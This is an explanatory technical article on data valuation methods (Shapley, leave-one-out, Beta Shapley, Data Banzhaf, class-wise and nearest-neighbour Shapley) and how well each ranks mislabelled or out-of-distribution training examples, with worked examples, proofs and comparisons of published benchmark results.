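# Data valuation as a detector of mislabelled and out-of-distribution examples

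## What is a data value, and which bad examples is it meant to find?

Data valuation is a group of machine learning methods that give each example in a dataset a number, its data value, for how much it helps or harms a model. Examples that improve the model get high values, those that make no difference get values near zero, and those that make it worse get negative ones. The field took its present form when Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, adapted for training data a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley had proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Part of their aim was to work out how to pay people for their data, for example by measuring how much each of a thousand patients contributed to a model trained on their medical records.

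The same values can also help find errors. A mislabelled example gives the model false information, so it should have a low value, and someone cleaning a dataset could check the lowest-valued examples first. How well this works depends on the method used to compute the values and the kind of bad example being sought. The evidence is much stronger for wrong labels than for data from the wrong source.

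### Utility, marginal contribution and the Shapley value

In supervised learning, a model learns from a training set, a collection of labelled inputs such as a photograph labelled "daisy" or an email labelled "spam". To check the model, its builders hold back a second collection, the validation set, and count how often the model's predictions match its labels. Work on data valuation usually assumes that the validation labels are correct, which means somebody has to have checked them.

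The utility of a subset $S$ of the training examples, written $U(S)$, is the score of a model trained only on $S$. For classification, the score is usually validation accuracy, as in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). A model without data can do no better than give the same answer every time, so *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) sets the utility of the empty subset, $U(\emptyset)$, to the performance of the best constant answer. With two equally common classes, that is an accuracy of 0.5.

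The marginal contribution of example $i$ to a subset $S$ is the change in utility from adding $i$ to $S$, $U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S)$. An example has one marginal contribution for each subset of the other examples, and these can differ in size and sign. A data value summarises them in a single number.

The leave-one-out value of example $i$ is the drop in utility when it is removed from the full training set $D$, or $U(D) - U(D \setminus \{i\})$. It needs only one extra training run per example. However, if a dataset holds two nearly identical examples, removing either one changes nothing, because the other is still there. Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this problem in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*. They valued a small two-dimensional dataset with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labelled each new point by a vote among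 the five closest training points. Only three training points had a non-zero leave-one-out value, and none did after the researchers added a copy of every point. Most of the non-zero Shapley values stayed non-zero.

The Shapley value uses all the marginal contributions. For a training set of $n$ examples it is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left[ U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S) \right]$$

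The binomial coefficient counts the subsets of a given size that leave $i$ out, so dividing by it gives the average marginal contribution of $i$ to subsets of that size. There are $n$ possible sizes, from 0 to $n-1$, and the factor $1/n$ averages over them with equal weight. Equivalently, we can add the examples to the training set one at a time in a random order and record the change in utility when $i$ is added. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders.

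Three properties of the Shapley value matter for finding bad examples. An example that never changes the utility of any subset gets a value of zero. Two examples that make the same difference to every subset containing neither of them get equal values. The values of all the examples add up to the total gain from training, $U(D) - U(\emptyset)$. The Shapley value is the only valuation rule that has these three properties and also meets a technical condition about adding utilities.

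The sum rule matters if the values are used to divide a payment, but it hardly matters for detection, as Kwon and Zou, and also Zhang and colleagues, point out. A search for bad examples uses only the order of the values, and multiplying every value by the same positive constant doesn't change that order. Dropping the sum rule permits a family of values called semivalues. A semivalue is any weighted average of marginal contributions in which the weight depends only on the size of the subset. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) lists the leave-one-out value and the Shapley value as semivalues. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the largest subset, and Shapley gives each subset size the same weight.

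Leave-one-out is a semivalue, so it meets all three of Ghorbani and Zou's conditions for fair valuation: the zero-value rule, the equal-value rule and the rule about adding utilities. They were wrong to write in the founding paper that it breaks them. It does fail the sum rule, but that matters little for detection. The case against leave-one-out as a detector has to rest on redundancy and on how it performs in tests.

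### Three examples, one of them wrong

A training set of three is small enough to do by hand. Say the task has two equally common classes, A and B carry correct labels, and C is mislabelled. The utilities, invented for the purpose, are these:

| Training subset | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

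Adding C to the empty set lowers utility from 0.5 to 0.3, a contribution of -0.2, because a model trained only on a wrong label does worse than guessing. Adding C to A alone or B alone lowers utility from 0.7 to 0.6, so its average contribution to subsets of size one is -0.1. Adding C to A and B together doesn't change utility. The Shapley value of C is the average of -0.2, -0.1 and 0, which is -0.1.

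A adds 0.2 to the empty set. It adds 0.2 to B alone and 0.3 to C alone, an average of 0.25, and 0.3 to B and C together. A's value is the average of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, which is 0.25. B is interchangeable with A, so its value is also 0.25. The three values sum to 0.4, the gain from 0.5 to 0.9.

Leave-one-out only compares the full set with each of the three pairs. Removing A lowers the utility from 0.9 to 0.6, so A gets 0.3, and so does B. Removing C leaves the utility at 0.9, so C gets 0, the same value as an example that has no effect. A rule that flags negative values therefore catches C with the Shapley value but misses it with leave-one-out. Leave-one-out still ranks C last here because neither A nor B is replaceable. In a training set of thousands, most correct examples are replaceable, so their leave-one-out values are also at or near zero, and C would be hard to distinguish from them.

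The calculation used eight utilities, one for every subset. A thousand examples would need $2^{1000}$, so in practice people estimate the Shapley value from a sample of random orderings of the examples.

Ghorbani and Zou stress that an example's data value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance score and the rest of the training set, so an example with no value in one setting can have a high value in another. A low value is therefore evidence that the example did not help this model, trained with these other examples, on this validation set, but it does not show why.

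### What can be wrong with an example

Wang and colleagues count mislabelled examples and examples with very noisy inputs as bad data. Other work adds out-of-distribution examples. These faults have different causes, and a method that finds one may not find the others.

Experiments usually create mislabelled examples by flipping labels at random. The experimenter takes a dataset with labels believed correct, picks some examples at random, and gives each a different label. With $K$ classes and a flip probability of $\varepsilon$, each wrong class has probability $\varepsilon/(K-1)$, whatever the example looks like. In *OpenDataVal*, a benchmark for comparing valuation methods, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023) corrupted 5, 10, 15 and 20% of their training examples this way. Random flips are popular because the experimenter knows exactly which labels are wrong and can grade the detector. They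 also resemble the slips that real annotators make when they know the right answer.

Many real errors are more systematic than that. Annotators confuse classes that look alike, so both the chance of an error and the resulting wrong label depend on the true class. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives crowdsourced image labelling as a typical setting. It also describes errors that depend on the individual input. A blurry X-ray, for instance, is more likely to be misdiagnosed than a clear one. Automatic labelling produces many errors of this sort. In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) used 19 text and tabular datasets labelled by hand-written rules, such as one that marks a film review as positive if it contains the word "pleasant". Depending on the dataset, these rules gave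 between 3% and 50% of examples the wrong label. Chibane and colleagues reasonably consider such labels closer to real label noise than random flips are.

Some researchers borrow terms from the statistics of missing data, calling random flips "noisy completely at random", errors that depend on the true class "noisy at random", and errors that depend on the input "noisy not at random". *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) notes that this scheme is not universally accepted, but the distinction matters. In *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025) cite earlier findings that robust models tolerate 20% uniform noise, while the same amount of class-dependent noise can reduce test accuracy by up to about 20%. A good score on random flips therefore doesn't show how well a detector would find the most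 harmful errors.

Feature noise damages the input but leaves the label unchanged. Ghorbani and Zou took 1,000 photographs of dogs and fish, added white noise to 100 of them, and computed Shapley values, repeating the test ten times at each noise level. The more noise they added, the further the average value of the noisy images fell relative to the clean ones. The fall is gradual, which makes sense because a model can still learn from a slightly grainy photograph. They show one lightly noisy image with a small positive value (0.00151) and a heavily noisy one with a negative value (-0.00118).

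An out-of-distribution example comes from a different source or population than the data the model is meant for. Myrtakis and colleagues created some by adding pictures of clothes to a training set of handwritten digits and giving them random digit labels. They also tested a milder case, in which one class in a tabular dataset became very rare. Data value is less reliable for detecting out-of-distribution examples than wrong labels, because an out-of-distribution example may not harm the model.

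An example can have a wrong label and also come from the wrong source. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) describes open-set noise, in which the true class of an example is not among the available labels. For example, a photograph of a fox in a dataset of cats and dogs has no correct label and does not belong in the dataset. Data collected from the web tends to mix several kinds of bad example. Ghorbani and Zou gathered 1,155 training images for a skin-lesion classifier by entering the names of seven lesions into an image search, and they expected the results to include mislabelled, poor-quality and unrelated pictures.

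Out-of-distribution inputs can also appear after training, when the model is in use. Detecting them at that stage is a different task, though it goes by the same name. Such an input was never in the training set and arrives without a label, so it has no marginal contribution and no data value. The practical question is whether to trust the model's prediction on it. A method's success at detecting these inputs doesn't show that it can clean a training set, or vice versa.

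Data valuation can also find bad demonstrations in a language model's prompt. Demonstrations are worked pairs of input and answer, and a few of them can show the model a task without any training. The definitions still apply if the utility of a subset is the model's accuracy when the prompt contains only those demonstrations. A demonstration with a wrong answer then counts as a mislabelled example.

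A correct example from a sparse region of the data can be hard for a model to fit, so a detector may wrongly flag it as an error. Chibane and colleagues illustrate this with a toy dataset in which one class made up 10% of the points and each class had five wrong labels. Their detector scored each label by a trained model's confidence in it, which is not a data value in the sense used here. Points in the smaller class got the lowest scores, including those with correct labels. Deleting those points would have removed much of what the model needed to learn that class.

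### How researchers score a detector

Researchers test a detector by deliberately adding faults to a dataset, computing the data values without using the record of those faults, and then comparing the values with the record. Several metrics can score this comparison, and random guessing gets a different score under each.

The inspection curve plots the share of wrong labels found against the share of the dataset inspected, as a human reviewer goes through the examples from the lowest value upward. Random inspection gives a straight diagonal, where inspecting 30% of the examples finds 30% of the errors. Ghorbani and Zou drew such curves for a spam filter with 600 wrong labels among 3,000 emails, and for a flower classifier and a clothing classifier, each with 100 wrong labels among 1,000 images. A perfect ranking would find every error after 20% of the emails or 10% of the images. Ranking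 by Shapley value took the fewest inspections in all three tests. Leave-one-out did reasonably well on the flowers, where the model was a logistic regression, and about as well as random inspection on the other two.

Other measures need a cutoff below which an example is flagged. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are bad, and recall is the share of bad examples that are flagged. It is easy to raise either one by lowering the other, so researchers often report their harmonic mean, $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall.

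What guessing earns on F1 is less obvious than it looks. Suppose 20% of the examples are bad and a detector flags a random half of the dataset. A fifth of its flags are right, so precision is 0.2. It catches half of the bad examples, so recall is 0.5, and F1 comes to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. That figure changes with the share of bad examples and with how many the detector flags:

| Share of bad examples | F1, flagging a random half | F1, flagging at random as many as are bad | F1, flagging everything |
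|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Flagging every example is useless, yet it gets a higher F1 than flagging half of them at random. That F1 also rises with the share of bad examples, so a score of 0.3 can be a good result in a dataset with 5% bad examples and worthless in one with 20%.

F1 scores are also risky to compare across papers because they depend on the choice of cutoff. Jiang and colleagues used k-means clustering to split the values into two groups and flagged the group with the lower average, which doesn't require knowing how many examples are bad. Their random baseline, on a physics dataset with 20% label noise, scored 0.29, as one would expect if k-means split the random scores roughly in half. Myrtakis and colleagues instead set the cutoff from the known share of planted faults. If a detector flags exactly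 as many examples as are bad, precision and recall are equal, and random guessing has an expected F1 equal to that share, so 0.10 in their main tests with 10% contamination. Someone cleaning a real dataset does not know the share, so a score computed this way somewhat overstates how well the detector would work for them.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad example ranks as worse than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives 0.5 however many bad examples there are, which makes AUROC the easiest of these measures to compare across datasets. But AUROC can be high even when most flags are wrong. Suppose that, at some cutoff, a detector catches 80% of bad examples and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. In a set of 1,000 with 200 bad examples, it flags 160 bad and 80 good, so two flags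 in three are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 are bad, the same detector flags 8 bad examples and 99 good ones, though its AUROC is unchanged.

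## Why does a wrong label lower an example's Shapley value?

A wrong label harms a model most when there is little other training data. It can determine every prediction when the training set has only one or two examples, but may change none when there are hundreds of correct labels. The Shapley value includes the harm in small subsets, while leave-one-out mostly misses it because it only measures the effect of removing the example from the full dataset.

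In an idealised case, a training set contains ten nearly identical pictures of cats, nine labelled "cat" and one labelled "dog". The model predicts the majority label and guesses at random if there is a tie or no data. Utility is the model's accuracy on similar cats. Adding the wrong label to an empty set lowers accuracy from 0.5 to 0. Adding it to one correct label creates a tie and lowers accuracy from 1 to 0.5. With two or more correct labels, it is outnumbered and changes nothing. Its Shapley value is the average of its contributions across the ten subset sizes, which are -0.5, -0.5 and eight zeros, so the value is -0.1. All ten examples' values must add up to 0.5, the gain from no data to the full set, so the nine correct examples share 0.6, or about 0.067 each. Leave-one-out gives all ten examples a value of zero, because no single removal changes the majority.

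The wrong label would still have a negative value if most of the ten labels were wrong, because a "dog" label can never raise accuracy on validation pictures of cats. The method therefore depends heavily on a validation set that somebody has checked.

Kwon and Zou looked for the same pattern in real data. They flipped 10% of the labels in training sets of 200 examples and plotted the average marginal contribution of correctly labelled and mislabelled examples to subsets of each size. The gap between the two groups was clear at small sizes but shrank as the subsets grew, and beyond about 150 examples their confidence bands overlapped on every dataset. The harm persists in larger subsets here than in the cat example, presumably because real inputs are more varied, and a subset of 50 may contain few examples close enough to the mislabelled one to outweigh it.

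### When do clean examples rank first?

Wang and colleagues proved that under one condition the Shapley value always ranks clean examples at least as high as bad ones. Split the training set into clean examples and bad ones. The condition is that for every clean example $j$, every bad example $i$ and every subset $S$ containing neither,

$$U(S \cup \{i\}) \le U(S \cup \{j\})$$

In other words, replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers utility, whatever else is in the training set. By the theorem, if there are $k$ clean examples, together they also have at least as high a utility as any other subset of size $k$.

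To see why the ranking follows, subtract the value of $i$ from the value of $j$. For a subset $S$ with neither example in it, the difference between their marginal contributions is $U(S \cup \{j\}) - U(S \cup \{i\})$, because $U(S)$ cancels. Now compare what $j$ adds to $S \cup \{i\}$ with what $i$ adds to $S \cup \{j\}$. Both end at the same set, so that utility cancels too, and the difference is again $U(S \cup \{j\}) - U(S \cup \{i\})$. Collecting the terms gives

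$$\phi_j - \phi_i = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i,j\}} \binom{n-2}{|S|}^{-1} \left[ U(S \cup \{j\}) - U(S \cup \{i\}) \right]$$

The condition makes every bracket zero or positive, so $\phi_j \ge \phi_i$. For the second part, we start from any subset of size $k$ and swap its bad examples for clean ones, one at a time. No swap lowers utility, and we end at the clean set.

The same pairing works for any semivalue with non-negative weights, including leave-one-out. The theorem allows ties, but the Shapley value gives every subset some weight, so it ranks a clean example strictly above a bad one if swapping them matters for even one subset. Leave-one-out uses only the bracket where $S$ contains all the other examples. In the cat example that bracket is zero, so leave-one-out ranks all the examples equally, which still satisfies the theorem.

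Wang and colleagues say that their condition generally holds for mislabelled data and any reasonable learning algorithm, and cite Kwon and Zou's plots as evidence. The plots don't establish this, because they show averages over subsets, while the condition has to hold for each subset and each pair of examples. It is easy to find a case where it fails. Suppose a nearest-neighbour classifier labels animals as cats or dogs by weight, and the subset so far contains only cats of about 4 kg. Adding another correctly labelled 4 kg cat changes nothing, since the classifier still labels every animal a cat. Adding a 7 kg cat mislabelled as a dog is worth more on this subset, because the classifier will then label every 20 kg dog correctly.

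A few exceptions like this need not spoil the ranking, because the Shapley value averages over all subsets and the condition is sufficient, not necessary. Failures that affect many subsets at once are more worrying. A clean example from a group that the validation set barely covers adds almost no utility to any subset, so a mislabelled example can easily match or exceed its contribution. If the validation labels share the training set's systematic errors, the wrong label may raise the measured utility. Some such condition is still needed, because the same paper also proves that without any restriction on the utilities, Shapley values can be no better than guessing at telling which of two subsets is more useful.

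### Estimating the values by retraining

The theorem is about exact Shapley values, which are out of reach for all but tiny datasets. Ghorbani and Zou estimate them with a procedure they call truncated Monte Carlo:

1. Put the training examples in a random order, and record the utility of having no data.
2. Add the first example, train a model on it, and measure its utility on the validation set. The change in utility is one sampled marginal contribution for that example.
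3. Add the next example, retrain on everything added so far, and record the change again. Continue down the order.
4. When the utility comes within a set tolerance of the full dataset's utility, stop training. Record a contribution of zero for every example still to come.
5. Update each example's running average. If $\Delta_i^{(t)}$ is its contribution in the $t$-th order, the new estimate is $\phi_i^{(t)} = \frac{t-1}{t}\phi_i^{(t-1)} + \frac{1}{t}\Delta_i^{(t)}$.
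6. Draw a new order and repeat until the averages settle.

The tolerance in the fourth step is based on the error in measuring accuracy with a finite validation set. This error is estimated by resampling the set and scoring the same model again. There is little point in measuring contributions more precisely than this error allows. Truncation also suits error detection because it mainly skips large subsets, where a wrong label has little effect.

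The estimates were close to the exact values in the cases small enough to check. On synthetic datasets of 4 to 14 examples with logistic regression, the two had a correlation of 0.984 to 0.995. In a separate test on larger synthetic datasets, computing only the first 25% of each order gave values with a rank correlation of around 0.8 with the untruncated ones. Truncation made the values noticeably less accurate, but it skipped the three quarters of the training runs that use the most data.

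Computing time is still the main obstacle. One order of $n$ examples can take $n$ training runs. Semmler and de Benito Delgado (2024), in *[Re] Classwise-Shapley values for data valuation*, used at least 500 updates per example on training sets of mostly 500 examples. That would be 250,000 training runs per dataset, or about 125,000 if, as they estimate, truncation cuts each order in half. A logistic regression trains fast enough for this to be feasible. Schoch, Xu and Ji (2022), in *CS-SHAPLEY*, put the running time at nearly four months for a small neural network on Covertype, a dataset for predicting forest type.

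Ghorbani and Zou also offer a version that needs less computation, for models trained by gradient descent. It makes a single pass through each random order, updating the model on one example at a time and recording the change in performance after each update, which avoids retraining. In the label-flipping tests, its values correlated only moderately with the truncated Monte Carlo ones, at 0.57 for flower images and 0.62 for clothing images, but it found the flipped labels about as quickly. A detector has to rank the bad examples near the bottom, but large errors in the order of the rest do little harm.

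Those label-flipping tests used three different models. The spam filter was naive Bayes, which combines word frequencies. The flower classifier was a five-class logistic regression on features from a large pretrained image network. The clothing classifier, which had to distinguish T-shirts and tops from shirts, was a small convolutional network. Each test computed utilities on a separate set of 1,000 examples.

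Leave-one-out unsurprisingly came close to random inspection for the spam filter and the clothing network. With 1,000 validation examples, accuracy can only change in steps of 0.001, and removing one email from 3,000 will often not change a single prediction. For the neural network, two training runs on the same data can also give different accuracies. But Naive Bayes has no such randomness, so randomness can't be the whole explanation. Wang and Jia consider it an open theoretical question why the Shapley value beats leave-one-out when training is deterministic. The fading effect of wrong labels is probably a large part of the answer, because leave-one-out has no signal left to use in the cat example, where nothing is random.

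### Giving small subsets more weight

If the signal is in the small subsets, equal weights are wasteful. Kwon and Zou add that the large subsets also contribute noise. They fixed one example, redrew the rest of the dataset repeatedly, and compared the size of the example's average marginal contribution with how much it varied. In simulations with 500 examples, this signal-to-noise ratio generally fell as the subsets grew. Their Beta Shapley value therefore lets the user choose the weights. Write $\Delta_s(i)$ for the average marginal contribution of example $i$ to subsets of size $s$. The value is

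$$\phi_i^{(\alpha,\beta)} = \sum_{s=0}^{n-1} p_s \, \Delta_s(i), \qquad p_s = \binom{n-1}{s} \frac{B(s+\beta,\; n-1-s+\alpha)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function, $B(a,b) = \Gamma(a)\Gamma(b)/\Gamma(a+b)$, and the weights $p_s$ add up to 1. Setting $\alpha = \beta = 1$ makes every $p_s$ equal to $1/n$, which is the ordinary Shapley value. Raising $\alpha$ shifts weight to small subsets. Raising $\beta$ shifts it to large ones, and the value approaches leave-one-out.

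Kwon and Zou compared several settings on 15 datasets, with logistic regression, 200 training examples and 10% of labels flipped. They used k-means to split the values into two clusters and flagged the examples at or below the mean of the lower cluster. The weights in this table follow from the formula with $n = 200$, and the F1 scores are their averages over the datasets:

| Score | Weight on subsets of fewer than 20 examples | Average F1 |
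|---|---|---|
| Subsets of size one only | 100% | 0.442 |
| Beta(16,1) | 80% | 0.458 |
| Beta(4,1) | 34% | 0.451 |
| Shapley value | 10% | 0.411 |
| Beta(1,4) | under 0.1% | 0.259 |
| Leave-one-out | 0% | 0.178 |

Flagging every example gives an F1 of 0.18 when 10% of labels are wrong, so leave-one-out was useless here. Beta(16,1) beat the Shapley value on 13 of the 15 datasets, tied on one and lost on one. Most of the gains were small, and the largest, about 0.15, were on a dataset of fraudulent card payments and one of truck faults.

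The first row is the most surprising. This score only compares models trained on two examples with models trained on one, yet it did better on average than the Shapley value. Such models are very inaccurate, but they are good enough to detect a wrong label. Kwon and Zou think the score did worse than Beta(16,1) because training on so little data often fails altogether.

They also flipped 10% of the validation labels, which makes these results more encouraging than they look. For two classes, if a random share $\varepsilon$ of validation labels is wrong, a model with true accuracy $a$ has an expected measured accuracy of $\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)a$. At 10% noise, every marginal contribution shrinks to 0.8 of its size on average but keeps its sign, so random errors weaken the signal without reversing it. Systematic errors would not cancel out in this way.

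Real label errors were harder to find. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and an earlier study had estimated that 5.85% of its test images were mislabelled. Kwon and Zou took the ten pairs of classes most often confused and looked for the errors in each pair separately. Beta(16,1) did best of the data values they tried, with an average F1 of 0.225, which means that precision, recall or both were below a quarter. On the three pairs with the most errors, all pairs of trees such as oak and maple, it scored 0.307. The method from the research group that had identified the errors, which uses a model's confidence in each label, scored 0.273. The data values were therefore competitive on real errors, but neither method was accurate enough to clean the dataset on its own.

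### Allowing for random training runs

Kwon and Zou used logistic regression, which gives the same model every time it is trained on the same data. Neural networks usually start from random settings and process the data in random order, so the utility of a subset changes from run to run. Wang and Jia measured this effect by valuing 20 CIFAR-10 images, five of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in the randomness of training. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for the Shapley value, so both rankings were close to random. The values of the mislabelled images overlapped heavily with those of the clean ones.

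Their alternative, Data Banzhaf, takes the plain average over all subsets:

$$\phi_i^{\text{Banzhaf}} = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \left[ U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S) \right]$$

The rule comes from the study of voting power. In the same five-run test, its average rank correlation was 0.856.

The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight, whereas the Shapley value gives every subset size the same weight. There is only one empty subset, so the Shapley value gives it a weight of $1/n$, and an error in its utility can distort the result a lot. Wang and Jia measure robustness to such errors by the safety margin, the smallest total change to the utilities that could reverse the order of two examples. The Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of all semivalues. For 20 examples, the margins of leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf are in the ratio 1 to 13 to 512, according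 to their formulas.

The advantage grows exponentially with the size of the dataset, but so does the number of utilities that can be disturbed. The theorem also assumes that the two examples differ on average by at least some fixed amount at *every* subset size. This is doubtful for a mislabelled example and a clean one, because Kwon and Zou's plots show the difference disappearing as subsets grow.

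The Banzhaf value gains stability but loses most of the contribution from small subsets. In a dataset of 200, about 95% of all subsets have between 85 and 114 members, so those sizes largely determine the value. In the cat example, the wrong label's Banzhaf value is about -0.01 and each correct label's is about +0.01, a gap of 0.02, compared with 0.17 for the Shapley value. With a hundred cats, the gap would be too small to measure.

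Data Banzhaf takes much less computation to estimate, though. The estimator draws random subsets, including each example with probability one half, and trains one model on each subset. An example's value is the average utility of the subsets that contain it minus the average utility of those that don't. Every training run contributes to the estimate for every example, which cuts the number of runs needed for a given accuracy by a factor of $n$ compared with sampling separately for each example. Wang and Jia prove that no other semivalue can be written as a simple difference of averages in this way.

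They tested detection on 13 datasets with neural networks, flipping 10% of the labels and flagging the lowest 10% of values. With that cutoff, guessing would score 0.10. They could not compute Beta Shapley on the four datasets with 1,000 or more examples, because its weights became numerically unstable. Averaging their F1 scores over each group of datasets gives:

| Score | Nine smaller datasets | Four larger datasets |
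|---|---|---|
| Data Banzhaf | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Shapley value | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Beta(4,1) | 0.42 | not computed |
| Beta(16,1) | 0.38 | not computed |
| Leave-one-out | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Data Banzhaf came first on six of the 13 datasets, more than any other score, and Wang and Jia conclude that it did best overall. However, its average is 0.33, slightly below the Shapley value's 0.35. Its stable ranking seems to have helped on the larger datasets, where every score did poorly, but not on the smaller ones. A score can rank examples the same way in every run and still put correctly labelled examples at the bottom.

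### Scoring each class separately

Beta Shapley and Data Banzhaf change the weights but keep overall accuracy as the utility. Schoch and colleagues change the utility, because an example can raise overall accuracy while lowering accuracy on its own class. They show two training images from the same CIFAR-10 class that produce the same change in overall accuracy, though one improves predictions for that class and the other makes them worse. The two images have the same ordinary marginal contribution, even though the second is more likely to be mislabelled or otherwise faulty.

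Their class-wise Shapley value uses a different utility for each class $y$:

$$U_y(S) = a_y(S) \cdot e^{a_{-y}(S)}$$

Here $a_y(S)$ is the number of correct predictions on validation examples of class $y$, and $a_{-y}(S)$ the number on all other classes, both divided by the size of the whole validation set. The two add up to overall accuracy. Suppose both are 0.40, so the utility is 0.597. An example of class $y$ that raises $a_y$ by 0.02 and lowers $a_{-y}$ by 0.01 increases the utility to 0.620. One that lowers $a_y$ by 0.01 and raises $a_{-y}$ by 0.02 reduces it to 0.594. Both examples raise overall accuracy by 0.01, but the second has a negative contribution because it lowers the utility.

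To value an example, the method draws a random set of examples from the other classes, holds it fixed, and estimates the example's Shapley value within its own class. It then averages the estimates over several hundred such draws. Schoch and colleagues prove that the utility must have this exponential form if it is a product of one function of each accuracy, gives priority to accuracy on the example's own class, and splits up consistently when the validation set is divided. Any base above 1 would work in place of $e$.

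The argument has a gap when labels are wrong. "Own class" has to mean the class given by the recorded label, since nobody knows the true one yet. Suppose a picture of a car is labelled "truck". Training on it pushes the model towards answering "truck", which could easily improve accuracy on real trucks and reduce it on cars. The class-wise utility would then give the gain on trucks priority over the loss on cars, the picture's true class. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the method helps with mislabelled examples.

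Schoch and colleagues shuffled the labels of 20% of the training examples in nine datasets and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. Guessing would score about 0.2. These are the averages of their results over the nine datasets, for logistic regression and for a support vector machine, another standard classifier:

| Score | Logistic regression | Support vector machine |
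|---|---|---|
| Class-wise Shapley | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Shapley value | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Beta Shapley | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The class-wise score beat the ordinary Shapley value on seven of the nine datasets with logistic regression and on eight with the support vector machine. All three losses were on the two datasets with more than two classes.

Semmler and de Benito Delgado repeated the work with the same datasets and models, 20 runs per experiment and more cautious error estimates. With logistic regression and 20% of labels corrupted, the ordinary Shapley value did as well as the class-wise one or better on most datasets. The class-wise value was clearly better on only two, both with very unequal class sizes. One was Covertype, where the ordinary Shapley value had done better in the original paper. The replication's abstract is more favourable to the class-wise method,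 saying that it helps detect corrupted labels in particular, but the detailed results support this only in comparison with Beta Shapley, Data Banzhaf and leave-one-out.

They also counted the examples that motivated the method, which raise overall accuracy on average but lower accuracy on their own class. Four of the nine datasets had a fair number of these, in some cases about 40% as many as the examples that raised both. But the class-wise score did not do consistently better on those four datasets, so it is not clear that such examples explain the method's successes.

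Data Banzhaf did poorly at finding corrupted labels in the replication, although it was the best method for finding the most valuable examples. Its small budget is probably not the reason. It used only 5,000 training runs per dataset, far fewer than the other methods, but a version with a much larger budget did no better. Semmler and de Benito Delgado guess that the small subsets, where a wrong label matters, contain too few wrong labels to affect the average, and that the effect is negligible in larger subsets. The cat example is consistent with this guess.

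Beta Shapley did much worse than the ordinary Shapley value in the replication, even with Beta(16,1), the setting that had done best for Kwon and Zou. Sampling error is a likely cause. Semmler and de Benito Delgado drew random orders, as in truncated Monte Carlo, and an example in a dataset of 500 is among the first 30 in only 6% of them. With 500 orders, that gives about 30 sampled contributions from those positions, which carry over 60% of the weight in Beta(16,1). Kwon and Zou had kept sampling until their estimates met a strict convergence test. Sampling small subsets directly is probably a better way to get their benefit, and it takes little compute because models train fastest on little data.

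## How do nearest neighbours make the values cheap, and what does the shortcut change?

A $K$-nearest-neighbour classifier needs no retraining because it only stores the labelled examples and takes a vote among the $K$ closest ones when a new input arrives. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, found an exact formula for this classifier's Shapley values, which removes the need to sample subsets. According to *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024), it is the only widely used model for which exact values are this easy to compute. Researchers call the result KNN-Shapley and often use it as a fast substitute for the values of other models.

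### The recursion

Take one validation example with label $y$, and number the training examples from the nearest (1) to the farthest ($N$). The utility of a subset $S$ is the number of correct votes among its $K$ nearest members, divided by $K$:

$$U(S) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{\min(K,|S|)} \mathbb{1}[y_{(k)} = y]$$

Here $y_{(k)}$ is the label of the $k$-th nearest member of $S$, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The empty subset has a utility of 0. As long as $N$ is at least $K$, the Shapley values are

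$$s_N = \frac{\mathbb{1}[y_N = y]}{N}, \qquad s_i = s_{i+1} + \frac{\mathbb{1}[y_i = y] - \mathbb{1}[y_{i+1} = y]}{K} \cdot \frac{\min(K,i)}{i}$$

The calculation starts with the farthest example and works inwards. Suppose $K = 1$ and there are four training examples, whose labels from nearest to farthest are wrong, right, right and wrong for this validation example:

- $s_4 = 0$
- $s_3 = 0 + (1 - 0) \cdot \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{3}$
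- $s_2 = \frac{1}{3} + (1 - 1) \cdot \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{3}$
- $s_1 = \frac{1}{3} + (0 - 1) \cdot 1 = -\frac{2}{3}$

The values add up to the utility of the full set, which is 0 because only the nearest example votes and its label is wrong. We can check the values by adding the examples in random order. The nearest example makes a correct prediction wrong if at least one of the two correctly labelled examples came before it, which happens in two thirds of all orders. The farthest example votes only if it comes first, and its wrong vote then leaves the utility at 0.

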